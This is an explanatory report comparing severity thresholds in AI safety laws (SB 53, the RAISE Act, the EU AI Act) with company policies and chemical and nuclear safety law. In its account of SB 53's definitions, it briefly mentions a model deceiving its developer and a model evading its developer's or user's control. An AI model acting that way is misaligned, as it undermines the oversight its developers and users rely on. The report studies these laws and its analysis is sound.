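# Fixed casualty and damage thresholds for defining catastrophic AI incidents

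## What does a severity threshold do in a safety law?

A severity threshold is a fixed amount of harm above which a legal rule or company policy applies. Most thresholds count deaths and injuries or add up financial losses. Regulators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and workplaces have used them for decades, and in 2025 California's legislature wrote one into SB 53, a law on artificial intelligence. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

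The same figure can have quite different effects, depending on the duty lawmakers attach to it and how they define the harm that counts toward it.

### Hazard, severity, probability and risk

The EU's main law on chemical accidents is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III. It defines a hazard as an intrinsic property of a substance or situation that could damage health or the environment. A tank of chlorine is a hazard whether or not it leaks. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, and probability is how likely it is to occur within a stated period.

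Seveso III and the EU's AI Act define "risk" differently. In Seveso III it means the likelihood of a specific effect, so a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a leak is already a complete statement of risk. In the AI Act it means the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) also use the combined meaning in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and note that people can express severity as an exact number, as a range or in words such as "severe". A lexicon from OPSS, the British product safety regulator, describes one scheme that sorts injuries into four categories, partly by whether the victim can recover.

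The simplest way to combine severity and probability is expected loss, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Three invented AI systems, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, show how much this measure can differ from a severity threshold. The examples involve no injuries or property damage, only the deaths listed.

| System | What can happen | Expected deaths a year | Can one incident cause more than 50 casualties? |
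|---|---|---|---|
| A | A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of one event that kills 10,000 people | 10 | Yes |
| B | A 50% yearly chance of one event that kills 40 people | 20 | No |
| C | 200 separate deaths a year, one at a time | 200 | No |

A cutoff of more than 50 casualties in a single incident can cover only System A, which has the lowest expected loss of the three systems. Even System A meets SB 53's definition only if a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as "foreseeable and material", and the statute sets no probability threshold for that.

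A threshold's effect also depends on whether it applies to harm that has happened or to harm that someone foresees. System A has about a 99% chance of causing no deaths in a decade. A rule that applies only after people die would very likely not cover it in that time, while a rule about foreseen harm would depend entirely on somebody's forecast. Many laws cover both cases. Britain's offshore safety rules, for instance, classify both a fire that kills someone and a fire with a significant potential to kill as major accidents.

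### Five jobs for a number

Safety laws use numerical thresholds to determine whom they cover, which scenarios a firm must assess, which events it must report, when a government may step in, and who is liable afterwards.

Coverage numbers seldom measure harm. Annex I of Seveso III uses tonnages. A site with 5 tonnes of substances in the most acutely toxic category takes on lower-tier duties, and at 20 tonnes it moves to the upper tier. SB 53 covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A firm can know its tonnage or computing total before anything goes wrong, but these numbers reveal little about danger. Koessler and colleagues call training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

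California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to review the coverage definitions every year and to favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. AGORA's text does not list the 50-casualty or $1 billion figures among the definitions for this review.

Those two figures mainly determine which risks a developer must assess. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the figures are part of that term's definition. A developer that foresees an accident with 30 deaths and little property damage therefore has no duty under this definition to assess it. Thresholds used for assessment are hard to apply because a firm must estimate the size of an event that has not happened. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies mostly asked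 whether a model could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. They argue that leaving out likelihood can make a limit too strict, since other factors may prevent the harm, such as malicious actors' lack of access to the model or defences that society has built up.

Reporting duties often have much lower thresholds. American employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) about any work-related death within eight hours and any in-patient hospitalisation within 24, according to eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, the official online text of the rule. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" to include the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health. A low threshold suits reporting because a report takes little effort, and a regulator who hears only about disasters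 has few chances to learn from smaller failures. SB 53 uses both high and low thresholds. Two of its four kinds of reportable incident depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, and so on the 50-casualty and $1 billion figures. These are actual harm from such a risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows the risk has materially increased. The other two, unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) and loss of control of a model, are reportable if they cause even one death or bodily injury.

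A severity threshold can trigger government intervention, as it does in Britain's offshore oil and gas regime. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its inspectors to investigate every major accident in *Selection Criteria for Investigation of Notified & Reported Incidents* (2017). A fire, an explosion or a loss of well control qualifies if it causes death or serious injury, or had a significant potential to do so, with no minimum number of victims. Other events arising from work qualify only if they kill or seriously injure five or more people, so the headcount matters only for accidents that the drafters had not thought to list. The regulator, not the operator, decides whether an event meets the definition. An investigation is a milder intervention than an order to stop work.

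Finally, a severity threshold can change what claimants must prove to establish liability, as it does in American nuclear law. Someone harmed by a reactor accident would normally have to prove in court that the operator was negligent. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, removes that burden if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The claimant must still prove the injury, its cause and its cost. The criteria, which date from 1968, are in eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*. The Commission must find both a substantial release of radiation beyond the site and substantial damage there. Damage is substantial if at least five people die or are hospitalised within 30 days, or if losses total at least $5 million.

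### The choices inside a threshold

"Five deaths or hospitalisations" sounds like one decision, but the drafters of the nuclear rule had to make at least five.

The nuclear rule had to specify which types of harm count. It counts people only if they are outside the plant and show clinical evidence of physical injury from the hazardous properties of the nuclear material. Financial loss includes clean-up, the lost use of property and the cost of sensible protective measures.

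Lawmakers had to choose the number, and other regulators' experience suggests that any particular figure is largely arbitrary. Until 1994, American employers had to report an accident that put five workers in hospital. OSHA (1994) cut the figure to three, and today it is one. An early draft of SB 53 required more than 100 casualties, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final law requires more than 50.

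Drafters had to define what counts as one event. The nuclear rule refers to an event made up of "one or more related happenings", which can include a chain of failures. The early draft of SB 53 counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the enacted version keeps only the single incident. This wording could be decisive for System C, because a court might conceivably treat 200 deaths from one product as a single course of conduct but could hardly call them a single incident. Fennell (2024), in *Lumps and Lapses in Tort Law*, finds the same issue throughout accident law, where the way courts group behaviour, precautions and events strongly influences who is liable, although they rarely discuss this grouping openly.

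A threshold also needs a rule for when harm counts as caused by an AI system. The AI Act counts harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly". SB 53 requires that the developer's model "materially contribute" to the harm, which is probably narrower. It also excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in substantially similar form.

Some thresholds also count only harm that occurs within a set time. OSHA's rule covers deaths within 30 days of the incident but hospitalisations only within 24 hours. The nuclear rule allows 30 days for both, so a cancer that takes ten years to appear will never count towards its threshold of five. Seveso III has no such limit, since its definition of a major accident includes danger that is "immediate or delayed".

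The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 showed how much these choices matter. A reactor suffered heavy damage, radioactive material escaped, and the state's governor advised some residents to leave. In April 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) conceded that the accident was extraordinary in the everyday sense but ruled that it did not meet the legal definition. The Commission put the highest dose that any real person received at roughly 75 millirem, and the threshold for the whole body is 20 rem, more than 250 times as much. Because the accident did not meet the radiation test, the Commission made no finding on damage. Its staff had already struggled to assess the damage, since residents were claiming for mental suffering, lost business and lower house prices, which were hard to value.

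By 2000, payments for damages and expenses from the Three Mile Island accident had passed $70 million, mostly for the evacuation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). That is more than 14 times the $5 million threshold, but the accident still didn't qualify as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, because the law requires that both the radiation and damage thresholds be met. The Commission also acknowledged that when Congress created the category, people expected a nuclear accident to involve a large, sudden release. Three Mile Island unfolded slowly. The Commission proposed new criteria in 1985 but withdrew them in 2000 and kept the old ones.

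### Why lawmakers like fixed numbers, and what they cost

A fixed severity threshold is appealing partly because it provides certainty. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts, from standards such as "reasonable care", whose content a court supplies afterwards. A fixed threshold is a rule, so a firm can look up its duties in advance. The firm also gets the same treatment as its competitors, because an official who checks whether there were 50 casualties has less room for favouritism than one who must decide whether an incident was "serious". Applying the threshold takes little effort, since lawmakers have already decided how much harm is enough and nobody has to decide it again for each case.

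A high threshold can also reserve an unusual legal regime for exceptional events. During the debate over the nuclear criteria, one commenter quoted a congressional committee's view that ordinary liability law could handle accidents that were not exceptional. Someone could similarly defend SB 53 against the example of System C by arguing that other laws deal with products that kill people one at a time, while SB 53 is for catastrophes. That defence is fair, provided the other laws do deal with such products effectively.

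A fixed threshold does not remove all uncertainty, though, because deciding whether it has been met can still take judgment. Congress wanted objective criteria so that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could decide quickly after an accident and speed up compensation, but the ruling on Three Mile Island still took more than a year. Lawyers for local residents argued that the radiation test was met if one imagined a child at the edge of the site who stayed downwind of the plant for the whole release. The Commission rejected this as unrealistic. But it accepted that radiation measurements always carry a significant margin of error, and said it would treat its thresholds as a guide rather than as rigid levels. Doses in the "tens of rems" would have been enough.

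The other drawback of a fixed threshold is that it is arbitrary near the line. If two accidents are identical except that one leaves 49 casualties and the other 51, a cutoff of more than 50 makes only the second a catastrophe in law, even though a faster ambulance or a miscount could account for the difference. Above the cutoff, another thousand casualties do not change the legal classification. Any rule of this kind will cover some events that hardly matter to its purpose and miss some that do.

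Kolber (2020), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, suggests "smoothing" the law where possible, so that a small change in the facts leads to a small change in the consequences. Seveso III does this to a small extent with its two tiers of duties, and SB 53 allows developers to use several tiers in their own frameworks. Tiers make each jump smaller, but they do not change what the law counts. Tiers at 10, 50 and 1,000 deaths in one incident would cover System B but still miss System C, whose largest incident is one death.

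## What numbers define an AI catastrophe today?

California and New York law both set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Some AI companies have used far higher figures in their own safety policies, and the EU regulates the most powerful models without a mass-casualty figure.

The figures are only part of each definition. SB 53 also limits how the harm can occur, so a disaster could kill several hundred people and still not meet the law's definition.

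### SB 53, phrase by phrase

The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", but the Act defines neither adjective. In ordinary legal usage a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would anticipate it, and material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. A developer therefore has considerable room to conclude that a remote scenario does not qualify.

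That judgement affects more than the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. Under the text in AGORA, a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The Act also protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, includes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called that wording "inherently subjective" and asked for a bright line. The bill already contained exact figures for casualties and damage by then, but these evidently had not given the groups the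 certainty they wanted.

The risk must come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. This covers models that the public never sees, including one that thieves copy from a company's servers. The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the main cause. For example, the risk of a terrorist killing people with a pathogen counts if the model gave the terrorist expert-level help.

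Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 11 deaths and 40 serious injuries are enough. Casualties and property damage count separately, so an attack that left 45 casualties and $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold. The statutory definitions, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, do not cover "serious injury" or "incident". They define property as "tangible or intangible", which probably includes stolen data and money in bank accounts. A late amendment excluded falls in the value of shares. If a cyberattack destroyed $200 million of a company's equipment and reduced its stock market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count.

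The single-incident requirement comes at the end of the clause, just after the words about property, so a lawyer could argue that it limits only the $1 billion test and that casualties may come from several incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read it as applying to both the casualty and property tests, and a court would probably agree.

The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

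- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is either a cyberattack or, for a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a hospital system built on a frontier model miscalculated drug doses and killed 60 patients in one night. The number of deaths would be high enough, but the case would probably fit none of these pathways. A dosing error is hard to class as an escape from control, and murder requires a guilty state of mind, which is hard to attribute to software. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, addressed that difficulty by covering conduct that would be a crime if a human did it "with the requisite mental state", but SB 53 has no such phrase.

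The Act excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse its model's advice on nerve agents by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably includes lawful military operations. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion seems to add little to the main definition.

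### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

Senator Scott Wiener introduced both SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis, sets out the earlier bill's definition of "critical harm". Harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had to involve "mass casualties", and the bill set no number and no financial alternative. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes by a model acting autonomously, had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The harm from cyberattacks could add up over "multiple related incidents". The definition also covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

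SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, a much heavier duty than SB 53 attaches to its definition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In the parts of his veto message that the committee later reprinted, he objected that the bill targeted models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings, but he did not criticise the harm figures.

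The first version of SB 53 to contain a casualty number used it for a narrower purpose, to define which risks employees were protected for reporting. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes the text of 27 March 2025, which also planned a public computing cluster but did not require developers to publish safety plans. The bill protected employees who reported a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable and material danger that a model "will result in" more than 100 deaths and serious injuries, or in damage above $1 billion to "rights in money or property". The harm did not have to come from a single incident.

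By July the bill also required safety protocols and incident reports. Wiener used the figures from the whistleblower protections to define which dangers a company had to plan for under these new duties. The causal test was now looser, with "materially contribute" replacing "will result in", but the harm had to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), for the hearing of 16 July, prints this version and amendments that Wiener had accepted, one of which lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50.

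Further amendments in September limited the definition to a single incident and narrowed the pathways. In July, a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" was enough, but under the final Act a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight or the attack fits another pathway.

Together these changes make it hard to say whether SB 53 became stricter during 2025. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to help write malware, directs the attack itself, and shuts down a group of hospitals, killing 120 patients. The July draft covered that risk even before the threshold was cut from 100 to 50. The enacted law probably does not, because humans supervised the attack throughout. The enacted law is stricter if a model attacks hospitals on its own, since 51 deaths or serious injuries are enough.

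The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The harm had to come through one of the same four kinds of weapon, or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Including recklessness and gross negligence would cover some killings, such as manslaughter, that SB 53's list of four crimes leaves out.

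The original RAISE Act also set conditions for holding a developer responsible when another person used its model to cause harm. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better safeguards had to be reasonably capable of preventing or reducing the harm. SB 53 addresses these issues only through the words "materially contribute".

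Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the condition that the legislature amend it. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) dates the enactment to 19 December 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul had reportedly threatened a veto unless California's law replaced the whole text. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a version that took much of its wording from California's law and kept several provisions of the original bill.

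The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the RAISE Act's original article, including its harm definition, and adopts California's definition almost word for word. This includes the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds, the single-incident requirement and the exclusion of lost share value. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

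New York halved its casualty figure but weakened other parts of the law. The original prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law drops that prohibition and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It does make the figures a little easier to revisit. California's yearly review covers only the definitions of who is regulated, whereas a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the law.

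Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026.

### Why 50, and why $1 billion?

The California committees gave no reason for either figure in their commentary on SB 53. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee restated the definition. In July the Assembly committee gave reasons for most of its amendments. For example, it explained that a new $100 million revenue test would spare small startups, and noted that Anthropic had recently proposed the same figure. It did not mention halving the casualty threshold. That change appears only in the marked-up text of the bill, which follows a sentence about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments".

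The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did defend having a high threshold. In July, it wrote that the 100-person version of the definition would capture "only the most dire situations". That is a reason to set the threshold well above an ordinary accident, but it would support 30 or 500 people about as well as 100. The September analysis does not repeat the remark. The committee justified the pathways more fully, arguing that each of the listed capabilities would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models. This followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had convened after his veto, which wanted lawmakers to concentrate on risks that AI adds to those from older technologies such as search engines.

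Neither side seems to have disputed the numbers. In the excerpts that the committee printed in September, the trade groups attacked the revenue test, the whistleblower rules and the penalties, but not the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. Anthropic supported the bill and described its subject loosely, as "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". The committee's July and September summaries were also loose, referring to risks that would cause more than 100 or 50 "deaths", although the bill counted serious injuries too.

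If lawmakers considered the casualty and damage thresholds equally serious, setting them at 100 people and $1 billion implied that one death or serious injury was as bad as $10 million in property damage. Lowering the casualty threshold to 50 without changing the $1 billion doubled that figure to $20 million. Perhaps nobody intended the thresholds to be equivalent, but then the law has no stated basis for choosing either number or for treating both harms as the same kind of catastrophe.

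New York switched from 100 to 50 because Hochul wanted California's text. Consistency helps developers that must comply in both states, but it is not evidence that 50 is the right number, and the agreement between the two states should not count as two independent judgements.

### Numbers in company policies

Some developers set much higher figures before the state laws existed. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, harm was severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, these figures are 40 and 200 times those in SB 53.

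xAI was closer to the legislators. Its 2025 *Risk Management Framework* concentrated on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of the same year described catastrophic outcomes in words, as devastating, large in scale and potentially irreversible, without a casualty figure.

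In practice companies rely more on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for extra safeguards. The July analysis of SB 53 quotes two examples. A model met Google's threshold for cyberattacks if it could significantly assist with high-impact attacks and so reduce their cost by a factor of ten or more. A model met OpenAI's threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A company can test for these abilities before anyone is hurt, and the committee added that outside experts can repeat the tests. Neither threshold specifies a number of deaths, so someone still has to judge how much harm the ability could cause.

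The size of the harm threshold probably matters less for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. A pathogen that spreads between people could pass 50 casualties and go on to thousands, so a company would want to test for it under either definition. A cyberattack is more likely to cause damage that falls between the two thresholds. NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage by a common estimate, which is ten times SB 53's threshold but far below the other definition's hundreds of billions.

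A company may keep a higher figure for its own purposes, but SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to address catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed. That was a fair description of publishing safety frameworks and test results, but not of the harm threshold, at least for a company whose policy set its threshold at thousands of deaths.

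### The European Union's definitions

The EU's AI Act sets no number of deaths or amount of money in its definition of "systemic risk", the central term in its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. It also doesn't require the harm to come from one event. Under Article 3, the risk must be specific to these models' high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale through the products and services built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

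The AI Act does use a number to decide which models to regulate. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure. Both Assembly analyses of SB 53 quote the expert group that Newsom convened, which pointed out that EU regulators can also consider other measures, such as a model's number of business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulators to a dangerous model that the numerical tests miss.

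The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble SB 53's pathways. SB 53 has no counterpart to manipulation, whose harm may be spread too thinly across a population to be measured in casualties. Signatories define their own tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do.

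The AI Act's "serious incident" has a much lower threshold than any of the American harm definitions. It covers harm to a single person, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Each of the 200 separate deaths in the earlier System C example could qualify, although together they do not count as one catastrophe under SB 53. The drawback is that developers have less certainty, because no number defines a "significant impact" and a company and a regulator may honestly disagree about how large it must be.

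The table sets the main definitions side by side.

| Definition | People | Money | Must the harm come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 version (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, except for weapons | No; cyberattack harm could span related incidents |
| SB 53, March 2025 draft | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | No |
| SB 53, early July 2025 draft | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
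| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic policy, 2023 | Thousands killed (example) | Hundreds of billions of dollars (example) | Not specified |
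| OpenAI policy, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified |
| xAI policy, 2025 | More than 100 killed | Over $1 billion | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No number | No number | No |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One killed or seriously harmed | "Serious harm" to property | Yes, but one victim is enough |

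## How does chemical safety law use numbers to classify plants and accidents?

Under SB 53, casualty and damage figures determine which risks a developer must assess. Seveso III, the EU's main law on chemical accidents, instead regulates sites according to the tonnage of dangerous substances they hold. Their operators must prevent any accident that would seriously endanger people or the environment, with no minimum number of victims. Figures for deaths, injuries and damage matter only after an accident, when a national government has to decide whether to notify the European Commission.

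American chemical rules also start from quantities, but they depend more on lists of named chemicals. Many serious accidents have involved chemicals that were not on the lists.

### Tonnes and tiers

A qualifying quantity is the tonnage at which duties begin. Annex I of the directive gives qualifying quantities for 21 categories of hazard, such as flammable gases, and for 48 named substances, which follow their own entry instead of their category's. Most entries have two figures, one for each tier of duties. The European Parliament and Council set very different figures for different substances:

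| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol, diesel and similar fuels | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Ammonium nitrate, fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Methanol | 500 | 5,000 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Methyl isocyanate | None | 0.15 |
| Dioxins and related compounds | None | 0.001 |

A site that holds a kilogram of dioxin goes straight to the upper tier, while a fuel depot gets there only at 25,000 tonnes.

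The operator must count the largest amount likely to be on the whole site at any one time. The count includes substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control, even if the operator never buys, sells or stores them. The directive does not cover transport, so chlorine in a factory's storage tank counts but chlorine on a train passing through a town does not.

A lower-tier operator must tell the authorities what it holds and what surrounds the site. It must also write a policy for preventing major accidents, put it into practice and review it at least every five years. An upper-tier operator must also produce a safety report that describes how major accidents could happen, how far their effects would reach, and either how likely each one is or the conditions that would cause it. According to IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022), upper-tier sites also need an emergency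 plan for the site, written by the operator, and one for the area outside, written by the authorities.

Inspectors must visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless the authority has drawn up a different schedule based on each site's hazards. Operators in both tiers must take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and be able to prove to the authority that they have done so. The authority can close a site whose measures are seriously deficient.

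### Adding up the fractions

A site could hold a little less than the qualifying quantity of several poisons and be more dangerous than a site that holds just enough of one. Seveso III deals with this through a summation rule. The operator divides the amount of each substance (q) by its qualifying quantity (Q) and adds the results:

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + …

The operator calculates the total once with the lower-tier quantities and once with the upper-tier ones. If either total is 1 or more, the duties for that tier apply.

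Suppose a plant holds 5 tonnes of chlorine, 20 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia and 1 tonne of hydrogen sulphide, all of which are toxic to breathe. The lower-tier quantities are 10, 50 and 5 tonnes, so no single substance reaches its limit. But the sum does:

5/10 + 20/50 + 1/5 = 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.1

The plant is therefore in the lower tier. With the upper-tier quantities of 25, 200 and 20 tonnes, the total is 0.35, so the heavier duties don't apply. If the operator cut its chlorine to 3.5 tonnes, the lower-tier total would fall to 0.95 and the regime would no longer cover the plant.

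Under the rule, the operator calculates separate totals for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the duties apply if any total reaches 1. A site with 4 tonnes of hydrogen (0.8 of its lower-tier limit) and 0.2 tonnes of phosgene (0.67 of its limit) would stay outside the directive, because hydrogen's flammability counts as a physical hazard and phosgene's toxicity as a health hazard. The operator can also ignore stocks of up to 2% of a qualifying quantity if they are kept where they could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

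SB 53 has no equivalent rule for combining different kinds of harm. The earlier example attack, with 45 casualties and $900 million in damage, meets neither threshold. Under a summation rule, it would score about 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and easily qualify. Legislators would have to accept that 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage are equally serious, as the Act's two thresholds already imply.

### A major accident in words

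The directive defines a major accident without numbers. The European Parliament and Council describe it as an occurrence "such as a major emission, fire, or explosion" that results from uncontrolled developments at a covered site, involves a dangerous substance, and seriously endangers human health or the environment. The danger may be immediate or delayed, and inside or outside the site. The wording has barely changed since the first version of the law, EEC (1982).

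The definition requires serious danger but not actual harm, so a large chlorine leak can qualify even if the wind carries it away from everyone. The operator must also plan for any accident that meets the definition, whatever its scale. A chemical company that foresees an explosion that could kill 30 people has to take measures against it, whereas SB 53's casualty threshold excludes an accident of that size.

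The drawback of this definition is that it is vague. IEEP calls it "not precise", and two competent engineers could disagree about when a danger becomes serious. This is probably workable in the EU because inspectors visit the sites and authorities examine the safety reports, so an operator that reads "serious" too narrowly has to defend its reading. SB 53 has no comparable inspections, and a legislature that relies on companies to apply a definition themselves has more reason to include a number.

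### The numbers in Annex VI

After a major accident, the operator must inform the local authority as soon as practicable. This duty depends only on the verbal definition. Numbers become relevant when the government decides whether to report the accident to the Commission, which it must do within a year if the accident meets any one of the criteria that the European Parliament and Council list in Annex VI:

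| Type of consequence | Minimum for notification |
|---|---|
| Substance involved | 5% of the upper-tier qualifying quantity |
| Deaths | One |
| Injuries on the site | Six people in hospital for at least 24 hours |
| Injuries outside the site | One person in hospital for at least 24 hours |
| Homes outside the site | Damaged and unusable |
| Evacuation or confinement | More than 2 hours, and at least 500 person-hours |
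| Loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone | More than 2 hours, and at least 1,000 person-hours |
| Property | €2 million on the site, or €500,000 outside it |
| Land | 0.5 hectares of protected habitat, or 10 hectares of other habitat or farmland |
| Water | 10 km of river or canal, 1 hectare of lake or groundwater, or 2 hectares of delta, coast or sea |
| Other countries | Any effect across a border |

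The thresholds are lower for harm outside the plant than inside it. An accident qualifies if it puts one neighbour or six workers in hospital, and the threshold for damage to neighbours' property is a quarter of the on-site figure. Presumably this is because the neighbours did not choose to work with dangerous chemicals.

The evacuation test multiplies the number of people by the number of hours. An accident that keeps 200 people indoors for three hours totals 600 person-hours and qualifies, while one that keeps 80 people indoors for six hours totals 480 and does not. This is a small-scale aggregate criterion because it adds up disruption that is minor for each person, but only within one accident.

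Under the first row of the table, a major accident qualifies if it releases enough of a dangerous substance, even if nobody is hurt. For chlorine, the threshold is 1.25 tonnes, which is 5% of the upper-tier quantity. Governments should also notify the Commission of accidents and near misses that meet none of the numerical criteria but are "of particular technical interest" for preventing accidents, which lets experts share lessons from them.

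The directive also makes its accident criteria (Annex VI) easier to change than the tonnages it uses to classify plants (Annex I). The Commission can adapt the criteria to technical progress, within limits, but changing the tonnages takes new legislation. SB 53 does roughly the opposite, with a yearly review of its coverage definitions but not of its harm figures.

In 2022 the directive covered 11,059 sites in the EU, about 43% of them in the upper tier, according to the European Commission's *On the Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). For 2019 to 2022, the Commission's database contained 87 published events: 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one event classed as "other". That is about 15 major accidents a year. The report's conclusion gives 22 a year, which seems to count all 87 events. Both figures may rise, because governments can take up to two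 years to publish an accident.

Governments most often gave the quantity of the substance as their reason for reporting an accident, followed by the interest of its lessons and damage to property. The European Commission counts 40 deaths in its text and 24 in a chart, without explaining the difference. Even the higher figure, a four-year total for the whole EU, is below the 50 casualties that SB 53 requires from one incident, so a threshold of more than 50 deaths would have excluded every accident from the EU's database for those years.

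The Commission regards the low number of accidents as evidence that the directive works. It may well be right, but the report does not compare covered sites with similar sites outside the directive, so readers cannot tell from the figures alone how many accidents the law prevented.

### The American rules

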